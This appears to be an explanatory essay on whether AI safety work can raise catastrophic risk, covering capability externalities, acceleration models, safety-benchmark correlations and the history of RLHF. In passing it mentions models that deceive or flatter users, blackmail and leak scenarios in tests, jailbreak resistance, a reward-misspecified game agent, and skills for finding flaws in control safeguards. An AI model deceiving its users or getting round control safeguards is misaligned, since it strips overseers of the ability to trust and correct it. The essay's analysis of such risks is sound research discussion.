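# Can AI safety measures raise the risk of catastrophe?

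## What does it mean for a safety measure to raise risk?

AI safety is the research, company practice and public policy aimed at keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. People usually argue about whether its methods work well enough. A narrower debate, much of it among people who take the danger seriously, is about whether some of those methods have made a catastrophe more likely than it would have been without them.

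The claim that safety measures raise risk commonly takes four forms. First, safety research may produce findings that also make AI systems more powerful, which would bring dangerous systems sooner. Second, preference training, which adjusts a model towards outputs that people rate highly, may have turned an erratic technology into a product that sells, with the revenue paying for stronger models. Third, several frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, were founded with reducing AI risk as a main purpose, and their entry may have intensified the race that worried their founders. Fourth, regulation may shift development from developers who obey the rules to less careful ones whom the rules do not reach.

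### Catastrophe, capabilities and safety work

People who write about AI catastrophe use different thresholds for it. Under the law on frontier models that California adopted in 2025, a risk is catastrophic if a model could, among other things, contribute to the death or serious injury of about 50 people, cause $1 billion in damage or evade its developer's control, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's guide, *California's SB 53*. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reserve the term "global catastrophe" for an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The dispute over whether safety measures backfire mostly concerns the upper end of that range, particularly what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a loss of control scenario, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with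 no clear path to regaining it.

No such event has ever happened, so nobody can estimate its probability from past frequencies, and the published figures are judgements. Shulman and Thornley report the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance that an AI catastrophe will destroy humanity's long-term potential in the next century. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

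Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them in given conditions. Safety is a separate property, meaning that the system is unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction. A gain in capabilities can make a system more or less safe. The textbook chapter *Safety and General Capabilities* gives the example of a language model that becomes better at avoiding harmful answers as it grows more capable, and for the same reason may become better at deceiving people. Those who count faster progress as a harm therefore need a further premise, usually that if dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, researchers and governments have less time to prepare. Acceleration is the amount of time by which an action brings forward the arrival of these capabilities.

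*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides safety research into four areas. Robustness research helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations. Monitoring research detects hazards such as misuse or hidden functions in a model. Alignment research tries to make systems less hazardous, for instance less dishonest or less inclined to seek power. Systemic safety research deals with the surrounding institutions. A safety measure can also be something other than research, such as a statute or the founding of a company.

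### Efficacy and the break-even probability

A safety measure's efficacy, e, is the fraction by which it lowers the probability of catastrophe. If that probability is p without the measure, it is p × (1 − e) with it. An efficacy of 1% lowers a 10% risk to 9.9%, since the 1% is a share of the existing risk. A measure raises risk when its efficacy is negative. For example, an efficacy of −1% raises the same 10% risk to 10.1%.

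Efficacy also settles how likely a catastrophe has to be before a measure is worth buying. If the catastrophe would cause a loss L, the measure's expected benefit is p × e × L, and the measure is worth its cost C when that benefit exceeds C. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p* = C / (e × L)

Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and has an efficacy of 1% against a catastrophe that would destroy $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. Then e × L is $1 trillion, and the break-even probability p* is $10 billion divided by $1 trillion, or 1%. The measure is worth its cost to anyone who thinks the catastrophe is more likely than that. If the efficacy were only 0.1%, p* would rise to 10%. At 0.01% it would reach 100%, and the measure would break even only if the catastrophe were certain.

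The size of the loss matters just as much. Jones notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. Applying that value to the 5 billion deaths in Shulman and Thornley's definition puts L at $50 quadrillion and lowers the break-even probability for the same measure to 0.002%. This valuation is generous, since most of the deaths would be in poorer countries, which use lower figures. With a loss that large, almost any measure with positive efficacy passes the test, and its price matters very little. The remaining question is the value of e, and above all whether it is positive.

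The method comes from work on other dangers. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, used it to compare defences against a repeat of the hijackings of 11 September 2001. One was a light barrier that blocks access to the cockpit whenever its door opens in flight, which would cost $13.5 million a year for all American airliners. They found it worth the money if the annual probability of an attack that would otherwise succeed exceeds 0.5%, or one attack in 200 years. The air marshal service, at $1.2 billion a year, would be worth the money only if there were more than two such attacks every year. The method is useful because the analyst can work out how likely an attack would have to be to justify a defence without knowing how likely it actually is. The decision-maker then judges whether the real probability is higher.

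The analyst does need to know at least whether the efficacy is positive, though. Going from p × e × L > C to p > C / (e × L) means dividing both sides by e × L, which preserves the inequality only if e is positive. A measure with negative efficacy is never worth buying, because it adds expected loss to its cost, and the added loss grows with the probability of catastrophe. In the worked example, an efficacy of −1% at a 10% risk would add $100 billion of expected loss to the measure's $10 billion cost. The formula would nonetheless give a break-even probability of −1%, and since every real probability is higher than that, a careless reader would conclude that the measure is always worth buying. Such a measure has no break-even probability, and one that might either lower or raise the risk needs a different formula that accounts for the chance of backfire.

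Analysts of AI risk have tended to assume that safety measures cannot raise risk. In Jones's model, the risk of extinction falls as spending on mitigation rises. The share of the risk that spending can remove ranges from none to all, so at worst the spending has no effect. At the baseline settings, spending equal to a full year of GDP removes a quarter of the risk. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios; the exceptions combine a low risk with ineffective spending. This conclusion may well hold even if spending could raise the risk, but the model cannot show whether it does.

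### Useless, mixed or harmful

People often confuse three claims about a safety measure. The first is that it does nothing, so the only loss is the resources spent on it. The second is that it has a harmful side effect but still helps overall. The third is that it does harm overall.

Suppose a piece of research lowers the risk by 3% through its intended use and raises it by 1% because it also speeds up capabilities. Its efficacy, or net reduction in risk, is about 2%. A critic who demonstrates the side effect may have found a reason to redesign the work or publish less of it, but has not shown that the world would be safer without it. To show that, the critic would have to estimate both effects and find that the harm is larger than the benefit. Defenders make a similar mistake when they answer a charge of overall harm by pointing to an undisputed benefit.

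Aviation has a clear case of a mixed effect. Airlines serving the United States had to install hardened cockpit doors by 2003, and as Stewart and Mueller point out, hijackers who get through while the door is open can then shelter behind it. The authors had nonetheless found in earlier work that the doors are very cost-effective. (A measure can also help and still not repay its cost, which is roughly their view of the air marshals. That is a complaint about price.)

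Clear examples of overall harm are harder to find, but there is a small one from tests of language models. *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an experiment in which models were given instructions meant to protect them against certain errors of reasoning. For one model, Mistral, and one type of vulnerability, the rate of fabricated answers rose from 0.40 to 0.88 with these guardrails, an efficacy of −120% in the terms above. Other models responded differently, and people who took a three-minute lesson on the same principles improved by 7.9% overall, so the designers could not have foreseen Mistral's result from the effect on people. This is a measured case of a safeguard that was worse than no safeguard, though an error rate in a laboratory test is very far from a catastrophe.

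Policy discussion tends to overlook the possibility that a safety measure could raise risk. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which must weigh the danger of ineffective or unnecessary regulation against the danger of allowing serious harm by going without safeguards. As described, both errors leave the risk unchanged or let it grow through inaction. A rule that itself makes a catastrophe more likely is a third kind of error, and waiting for stronger evidence is a much better response to it than to the other two.

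### Compared with what?

Each of these verdicts is a comparison with what would have happened if nobody had taken the measure. Stewart and Mueller build this into their formula by defining the attack probability as the likelihood of a successful attack if the security measure were not in place. Bengio and colleagues similarly use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that releasing an AI model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Comparing the danger before and after a measure is not enough, because if the danger from AI is rising every year for other reasons, it can keep rising even when the measure makes it lower than it would otherwise have been.

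In the guardrail experiment, the researchers could run the model with and without the instructions. Nobody can rerun the history of AI without a particular safety measure, so the comparison depends on a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, and that judgement can decide whether the measure counts as raising risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective interventions. For example, a weak law might have no effect on risk but use up the political will for a stronger one. Its efficacy would be zero compared with having no law, but negative compared with a world in which the stronger law passed.

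The most common argument in these disputes is that someone else would have done the work anyway. A researcher accused of speeding up capabilities may reply that another group was a few months behind with the same idea. If that is true, the researcher is responsible for only a few months of acceleration. But the other group's work would also have brought the same safety benefits a few months later, so anyone who uses this argument to discount the harm should discount the benefit too. In the earlier example, research lowers risk by 3% and raises it by 1%. If there was an 80% chance that somebody else would have produced it at about the same time, the expected benefit shrinks to 0.6% and the expected harm to 0.2%. Both are a fifth of their original size, and the research still lowers risk on balance.

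A project that appears to raise risk can lower it overall if the harm it does would mostly have happened anyway and the benefit would not. Suppose a project lowers risk by 1% through its safety work and raises it by 3% by accelerating AI development. If commercial pressure would have produced nine-tenths of the acceleration anyway, but only a fifth of the safety benefit would have come from elsewhere, the project's own contribution is a benefit of 0.8% and a harm of 0.3%. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) makes this kind of argument for the company's development of a technology it considers dangerous. It calls this "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the ground to others. The argument assumes that rivals would supply the capabilities but not the care. Both are empirical claims,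 and each needs its own evidence.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general form of "it is coming regardless" the technological completion conjecture. As quoted in *Differential technological development*, it holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture is only about whether a technology arrives, so even if it is right, the timing and what else exists by then can still vary.

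### Differential progress

That room for variation is the basis of differential progress, the aim of advancing safety faster than capabilities. In 2002 Bostrom proposed the broader policy of holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. A defence is worth most if it is ready before the weapon. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) use low-emission energy as their model, since developing it early can limit the harm from climate change. They suggest favouring technologies that make a risky technology safer, defend against it or can substitute for it. The approach requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to have some power over its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible, and they present the approach as one source of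 options among others for governing innovation.

Hendrycks and Mazeika turned the aim into a test that a researcher can apply to a single paper. The researcher measures how much a new method improves some safety metric, and how it affects general capabilities, such as accuracy on a standard task. Their example is anomaly detection, a model's ability to notice that an input is unlike anything it has seen before. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at this. A method that raises accuracy will therefore raise the anomaly score too, without making the model any safer than ordinary progress would have. Ordinary progress would not have produced an improvement in detection that leaves accuracy about the same. The baseline is again a counterfactual, the level of safety that would have come by default.

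A method can pass this test and still raise the risk of catastrophe. It might improve the balance between safety and capabilities by raising a safety score a great deal and capabilities a little, yet the small gain in capabilities might increase the risk more than the large gain in the safety score reduces it. There is no way to convert points on a safety benchmark into months of acceleration. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore advise more cautious researchers to look for methods that barely affect general capabilities, which mostly avoids the need for such a conversion.

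## How much does safety research speed up AI capabilities?

Safety research can make AI systems more capable as a side effect, which researchers call a capability externality. They disagree about how common these gains are, and even more about how much they speed up AI progress overall. Avoiding them all would mean abandoning a good deal of safety research, and whether that is worth doing depends on how large the gains are.

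### How safety work makes AI more capable

Safety research speeds up capabilities most directly when it produces a method that makes models both safer and more useful, and preference training is the leading example. Businesses also hesitate to rely on AI that makes unpredictable errors or states falsehoods with confidence, so research on robustness and honesty makes it easier to sell. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who did early work on preference training, argues that any robustness research that improves practical systems will have this effect. Others count only gains in general abilities such as reasoning and planning. They treat making a model's picture of the world more accurate as a gain in capabilities, but getting it to report its uncertainty properly as safety work. This narrower definition is easier to measure, but it leaves out the revenue from a more saleable product.

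Safety research can also produce insights that help engineers design better models. The usual example is interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. In early 2023, some researchers expected it to inspire new designs and cited one recent architecture as a first sign. A sceptic in the same discussion could not name any leading model that interpretability work had made more accurate.

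Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, are a third route. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, describe a benchmark as an implicit competition that influences where researchers put their effort and funders put their money. If a safety benchmark mostly rewards general ability, researchers will compete to improve general ability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) adds that benchmarking has historically gone together with maximising capability. The role of a benchmark can also change, as it did for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its creators hoped it would support experiments in scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on questions that the human supervisors cannot fully judge. Ren and colleagues examined it as a safety benchmark, and two years later Wang, Han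 and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, used it as half of their measure of general knowledge.

### Christiano's estimate

In 2023 Christiano complained that people were arguing about capability externalities without putting numbers on them, and he offered a simple model with three factors:

- A is the number of researchers working on existential safety as a share of all AI researchers. He put it at 1% to 10%, depending on how broadly one defines the work.
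- B is how much these researchers speed up capabilities if they take no care to avoid it, relative to how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
- C is how many times worse it is to accelerate capabilities by a month than it is good to accelerate safety research by a month. He guessed 10.

The product A × B × C is the harm done by safety research as a fraction of its benefit. Suppose A is 10%. In a year, safety researchers then add 10% × 10%, or 1%, to the year's progress in capabilities, which brings dangerous AI forward by about four days. Losing each of those days does as much harm as losing ten days of safety research, so the total harm equals the loss of about five weeks of safety research. The benefit is a full year of safety research, so the ratio is 10%. If A were 1%, the ratio would be 1%.

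C is the least obvious factor. When dangerous AI arrives a month sooner, the world loses a month of useful preparation, which includes new laws and institutions as well as safety research. Setting C at 10 means assuming that safety research is about a tenth of all this preparation. Christiano thought C had been much lower in the past, when there was little other preparation, and would rise as the wider world began to respond.

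Christiano then corrected an asymmetry in the model, which counts safety research as only a tenth of what makes the world safer but capabilities research as all of what brings dangerous AI closer. Better chips, experience with products and a growing supply of trained people also bring it closer, and he put the research share below 30%. That lowers the range to between 0.3% and 3%, and his own estimate was about 1%. He also thought that if researchers gave up the 30% of safety topics with the most worrying side effects, they would crowd into the remaining topics, where returns diminish. He guessed that this would set safety research back at least two to four times as much as shrinking all safety work evenly.

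He identified B as the main point of disagreement. His impression was that many people in the safety community would put it at about 1, meaning that safety researchers speed up capabilities as much as if they were trying to. He thought they would often say 10 for good alignment work. The table gives the harm as a share of the benefit for each value of B, with C at 10 and before his correction.

| | B = 0.1 | B = 1 | B = 10 |
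|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| A = 10% | 10% | 100% | 1,000% |

Safety research does net harm when the ratio exceeds 100%, which happens when B is greater than 1 / (A × C). This threshold for B is 10 if safety researchers are 1% of the field and 1 if they are 10%. Christiano's correction raises the thresholds to about 33 and 3.3, which leaves net harm only in the bottom right-hand cell of the table. Critics who set B at 1 therefore have a good argument for choosing projects carefully, but not for stopping safety research.

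A value of 10 would mean that safety researchers speed up capabilities ten times as much by accident as they would on purpose, which sounds impossible. The argument for it is that they think unusually hard about what advanced AI will look like, so they have ideas that other people miss. Christiano answered that capabilities researchers have plenty of clever ideas too, and that the field has consistently overrated such ideas compared with spending money on larger models. He thinks safety-minded people sped up AI mostly by correcting that mistake, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3. He counts this as deliberate capabilities work, but critics object that founding and running such laboratories should count as part of what the safety movement has done.

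The other factors need as much scrutiny as B. If safety research were a hundredth of the world's useful preparation, C would be 100, and with A at 10% the uncorrected ratio would reach 100% even at Christiano's value of B. The ratio also depends on the assumption that safety research produces safety. If only a tenth of the supposed progress is real, the ratio is ten times as high. Christiano replied that the real complaint would then be that the work is useless, and that it would be a bad use of time even without side effects. That is right for a researcher choosing a project, but useless research that speeds up capabilities even slightly still raises the risk of catastrophe.

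### Do small accelerations grow?

Christiano was replying to *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture. The post disputes the excuse that somebody else would soon have made the same discovery. It argues that few people work at the frontier of machine learning, so an idea that seems obvious to one researcher may not occur to the others for some time. If every alignment researcher relied on the excuse, the small accelerations would add up. The post also argues that early progress is exponential, so a slight push now could bring the deadline for solving alignment much closer.

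The last point is wrong for a true exponential. Suppose capabilities double every year and a discovery raises them by 10% overnight. Although the gap in capabilities between the two curves widens over time, every later milestone arrives log₂(1.1) years sooner, or about seven weeks, whether it was two years away or twenty. Another commenter noticed that the "small" push in the post's graph equaled a third to a half of all the time remaining.

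Other growth curves would better support the post's argument. In the simplest hyperbolic model, growth accelerates so quickly that capabilities become infinite at a finite date, and a 10% jump in capabilities removes about 9% of the remaining time. That is about eleven months if the date is ten years away and one month if it is a year away, so early pushes matter more in this model. The post gave no evidence that AI follows such a curve.

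Conjecture and Christiano also disagreed about capability overhangs, the gaps between what existing systems could do and what people have so far got them to do. Christiano argued that closing an overhang early makes progress faster now but slower later, because the easy gains are gone and other inputs, such as investment and computing power, take time to build up. He thought it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring the critical date forward by only half a year. In that case, a year is lost now and half a year is regained later. The two cancel out if time near the end is twice as valuable because safety researchers then have more realistic systems to study. Even so, he thought faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, while Conjecture would have put the date around GPT-2.

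Preliminary work by a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies technological trends, counts against Christiano's view. The researcher looked at past advances in AI and other technologies and found that a large advance seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress. The dataset was small and the work unpublished, so this is weak evidence.

Conjecture also argued that because advancing capabilities brings money and prestige, researchers will find reasons to do it more easily than they should, so those reasons need extra scrutiny. Hendrycks and Mazeika favour a strict rule that safety research should have close to zero effect on capabilities. Supporters of this rule similarly accept that the balance of safety against capabilities is what ultimately matters, but they don't trust people under competitive pressure to judge it. Christiano replied that ten units of safety with one unit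 of capabilities is better than one unit of safety with none. That seems right if the amounts are known, but the case for the strict rule is that they aren't, and that the person estimating them usually wants to do the project.

### Serial and parallel research time

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its pessimism about AI risk, objects to adding up months of progress at all. Suppose that aligning a very advanced AI system takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that many people work on at once. The other 100 consist of four lines of thought that each take 25 years, however many people join in. If such a system is 26 years away and a project brings it forward by two years, the 25-year pieces cannot be finished in time, and the project would be a disaster even if it completed all 900 person-years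 of the other work.

Soares thinks some alignment research can be done in parallel, while some has to be done serially. Thousands of people can study how current models behave at the same time. Finding the right concepts is slower, and may require a new generation of researchers to grow up with a flawed framework before any of them can replace it. He gives general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry as examples of work that took years of concentrated thought. On this view, a researcher who claims two units of alignment progress for each unit of capabilities progress is usually advancing the parallel work while shortening the time left for the serial work, and that time is scarcer. Soares makes an exception for some theoretical work on the foundations of agency, which might also advance capabilities but which he thinks addresses the main bottleneck. He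 would like to see more of it, as long as the researchers do not publish results likely to bring dangerous AI much closer.

Christiano disagrees with Soares that alignment research is serial while capabilities research is parallel, and says Soares presented no real evidence for this claim. The historical examples show that some intellectual problems have taken a long time, but not that alignment is one of them. Capabilities progress also has serial parts, such as building chip factories and training engineers.

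In Soares's example, a small loss of time turns success into failure partly because he assumes that the date when dangerous AI arrives is known. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to arrive at any time in a twenty-year window, and that the serial work will be finished somewhere in the middle of that window. Losing one month then lowers the chance of finishing in time by 1 in 240, or about 0.4 percentage points. A project that shortens the available time by a month could be worthwhile if its parallel work improved the odds by more than that. In Christiano's terms, Soares is claiming that C is very large for most alignment research. C would be infinite only if parallel work were worth nothing.

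### What safety benchmarks measure

The Safetywashing study gave this debate some of its first systematic data. Ren and colleagues suspected that developers could present ordinary gains in capabilities as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing. They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 capabilities benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capabilities score.

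The final step was to rank the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, with the safety scores oriented so that higher always meant safer. A Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 100% if the order is identical, zero if there is no relation, and −100% if one ranking reverses the other. For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. Anything below 40% counted as low.

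| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding long texts, used in oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | graduate-level science, used in oversight research | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | treating demographic groups equally | 33.2% |
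| Human Jailbreaks | resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harmful or power-seeking choices in games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked general capabilities closely, and a benchmark's subject was a poor guide to whether it did. For example, two measures of calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, gave very different results. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had a 20.1% correlation. This is because the Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right, so it improves with accuracy even if calibration does not.

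These correlations do not measure how much safety research speeds up capabilities. More capable models tend to score better on TruthfulQA, but this does not show that work on TruthfulQA makes models more capable. A researcher could train a model to avoid common misconceptions without changing its mathematical ability, and the correlation across 26 models would hardly change. Capabilities scores and TruthfulQA scores also both rise with the amount of computation used in training. The negative correlations have the same limitation. More capable models were more sycophantic, but eliminating sycophancy would not necessarily make them less capable.

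A high correlation does weaken the case for some safety research, because if the score would have improved anyway, the research has less benefit and its ratio of harm to benefit is higher than it looks. The worst case is capabilities research that is only labeled as safety, where B is about 1 and the safety benefit is close to zero. But some of that research would have gone ahead without the label, in which case the label did not cause the acceleration. To show that safety research caused it, someone would have to trace a technique from a safety project into leading models and estimate how much later it would otherwise have arrived.

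Later studies suggest that the correlations are less stable than they appear in the table. Wang and colleagues tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, measuring capabilities by scores on GPQA and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On a scale from −1 to +1, capabilities had a correlation of +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. When they added newer models, the second correlation weakened to −0.16, though the samples were too small to establish a real change. One safety measure had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU across the first nine models and 0.16 across twenty. Ren and colleagues used only 26 chat models, so their exact percentages may not hold for current systems either.

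In the same study, models with similar knowledge scores differed considerably in safety depending on which company had made them, although each company contributed few models. This would be surprising if safety simply followed from capabilities. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, also describes capability and safety gains as only partly correlated. It found that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than would be expected from general improvement. Safety research can apparently improve safety separately from capabilities, at least on the properties that current tests measure.

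### Improving capabilities on purpose

By 2026 some safety researchers wanted to improve certain capabilities deliberately. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny consider handing nearly all safety research and strategic decisions to AI systems. They think this is safest when the systems are only slightly more capable than the work requires. But the systems would need good judgement even where evidence is poor, and models tend to be weak at this. Improving that judgement ahead of other abilities could allow an earlier and safer handover.

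*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the safety research organisation Redwood Research, presents a measure of conceptual reasoning, meaning reasoning about questions that nobody can practically check by experiment or proof, as in philosophy or long-range planning for AI. The index combines three tests: how closely a model's ratings of arguments match those of human experts, whether its stated beliefs are consistent, and how well it handles problems in decision theory. In August 2026 the best model scored 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Scores had been rising at a roughly steady rate since late 2024, so a special effort to improve conceptual reasoning would have to beat that trend without raising other capabilities as much.

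WX Blog's *Define, measure, and improve reasoning qualities* points out that the reasoning that lets safety researchers speed up alignment would also let a misaligned AI take control. A critic of the plan argued later in 2026 that much the same weaknesses hold back alignment research and AI research, including poor judgement and unreliability on tasks without a known answer, so removing them would speed up both. The critic pointed out that training on logic problems has improved models' scores on unrelated mathematics tests. The instruction to "think step by step" started as a simple way to get better answers and later contributed to a generation of reasoning models. Even if philosophical skill didn't carry over to other fields, companies could apply the technique that produced it to something else.

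A defender who builds datasets of this kind replied that such broad transfer is unusual. A model could become much better at a rare language, for instance, without becoming better at debating in it. Moral philosophy and the foundations of decision theory are promising subjects for these datasets because much of the skill they require doesn't help predict experiments. Capabilities researchers had often told the defender that a philosophy dataset was too far from paying users' tasks to help much. Building datasets also carries less risk than inventing general training techniques. Companies already work so hard on automating AI research that a small safety team would add very little to that effort.

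The critic thought this last argument was hard to reconcile with the rest. If a few people can easily improve conceptual reasoning because companies have neglected it, and if conceptual reasoning helps AI research, then those people can also speed up AI research. The defender denied that the overlap is large, so the disagreement again depends on how much improvements in conceptual reasoning transfer to AI research. The defender was more worried about skills that companies are not trying to develop, such as finding flaws in the safeguards that keep an AI system under control. Safety researchers who improved those skills could do a lot of harm, because nobody else would have improved them.

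They also disagreed about what the extra skill would achieve. The critic expected trust to be the obstacle to a handover, since a brilliant alignment researcher that flatters or deceives its users is not much use. Soares's concern about time also applies here, because advocates of a pause and engineers developing ways to verify computing power need calendar time, and better AI assistants would not give them much more of it. The defender thought that current models were already aligned well enough to be useful, and that making them more competent would keep helping while that remained true. Defenders also pointed out that better AI researchers would multiply the labour available for safety. The critic thought the plan took unnecessary risks when other safety work looked equally promising, but did not claim that it would certainly do harm.

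Researchers could test part of this. The critic said a successful example of improving a narrow capability without a general mechanism might change their position. Researchers could train one copy of a model on philosophical arguments and another on an equal amount of unrelated material, then compare the two on conceptual reasoning and on AI research tasks. If the philosophical training greatly improved conceptual reasoning but barely improved AI research, that would support the defender's view that such gains transfer little within a model. The experiment would not show whether a company that read the results would use the same method to train a model that is better at AI research.

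## Did training on human preferences make AI commercially viable?

OpenAI used preference training to build ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced language models to the general public in November 2022. Critics argue that the money that followed brought dangerous AI closer. There is good evidence that preference training made models more useful, but its effect on the pace of AI progress is far less certain. Estimates of the speedup range from a few days to a few months.

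### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in text from the internet. It gains a lot of knowledge this way, but no particular tendency to do what a user wants. For example, researchers gave GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, a short program and asked what a list in it was for. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options without choosing one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, corrects this by training the model on people's judgements of its answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT:

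1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts and involved no comparisons.
2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers that the models had produced. A separate reward model learned to give each answer a score that predicted these rankings.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to earn higher scores. No person had to read these answers.

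The reward model converts scores into predicted choices with a simple formula. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then:

P(a person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the contractors' rankings as well as possible.

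The reward model only approximates what people like, so a language model trained too hard to maximize its score will produce answers that the reward model scores too highly. To limit this, the third step subtracts a penalty from the score that grows as the language model's answers become less like those it gave after the first step.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues first made training on human preferences work with large neural networks. Their systems played Atari games and controlled simulated robots while a person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. After 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, a simulated robot could do backflips, which are hard to specify with a formula. The method was also cheap. About 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game would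 cost $36 at the American minimum wage, and the computing would cost $25.

The researchers, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, were trying to address a safety problem. It is hard to write down a goal such as cleaning a table, and a system given a badly written goal may satisfy the formula without doing what its designers wanted. They thought a way to communicate people's actual objectives to AI systems would be a significant step towards solving this. They also aimed for usefulness from the start, hoping to make reinforcement learning practical for complex real-world tasks.

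Their experiments also produced a small example of the problem. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the system that played Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, because its reward model had captured only part of the game's goal. It would then repeat the same rally endlessly.

Christiano saw RLHF as a first step towards methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Like RLHF, these methods have to learn from expensive human judgements, and before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought this was impractical. He wanted to show it could be done, so that people would start working on the harder problems.

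In 2019, Geoffrey Irving's team at OpenAI finished its first project applying RLHF to language models. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and improved the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Some team members then began the work that became InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike, who had co-written the 2017 paper with him, replaced him.

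OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, but added conversations in which trainers had written both sides. The company started from a newer model in its GPT-3.5 series and offered the chatbot free as a "research preview". It described RLHF as a safety measure that had substantially reduced harmful and untruthful answers. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its launch, and could not recall a consumer internet service that had grown faster.

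### What the InstructGPT comparisons show

To test InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to compare its answers with those of other models, using prompts from customers whose data the team had kept out of training. The contractors preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, to the full GPT-3 with 175 billion. The table gives results for the largest InstructGPT, which also had 175 billion.

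| InstructGPT compared with | How often contractors preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt that helps it follow instructions | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning only | 73% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0, a similar collection | 79% |

The final training run for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. OpenAI's alignment team concluded that RLHF had done more to make the model helpful than a hundredfold increase in size would have, and that for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. This clearly supports the critics' argument that RLHF was commercially valuable.

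The small model did not contain more knowledge than the large one, though. RLHF initially made the models worse at several standard tests of reading and translation, and the team recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in. If capabilities are the tasks a model could perform with enough effort from the user, RLHF barely changed them, but it greatly reduced the effort needed, and most customers would pay for that too.

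The researchers had a safety reason for wanting to recover the lost performance, which they called an "alignment tax". They worried that developers would not adopt a method with a high tax. A safety method that improves the product is even more attractive to developers than one that does no damage, so the methods most likely to spread are also the ones most likely to raise revenue.

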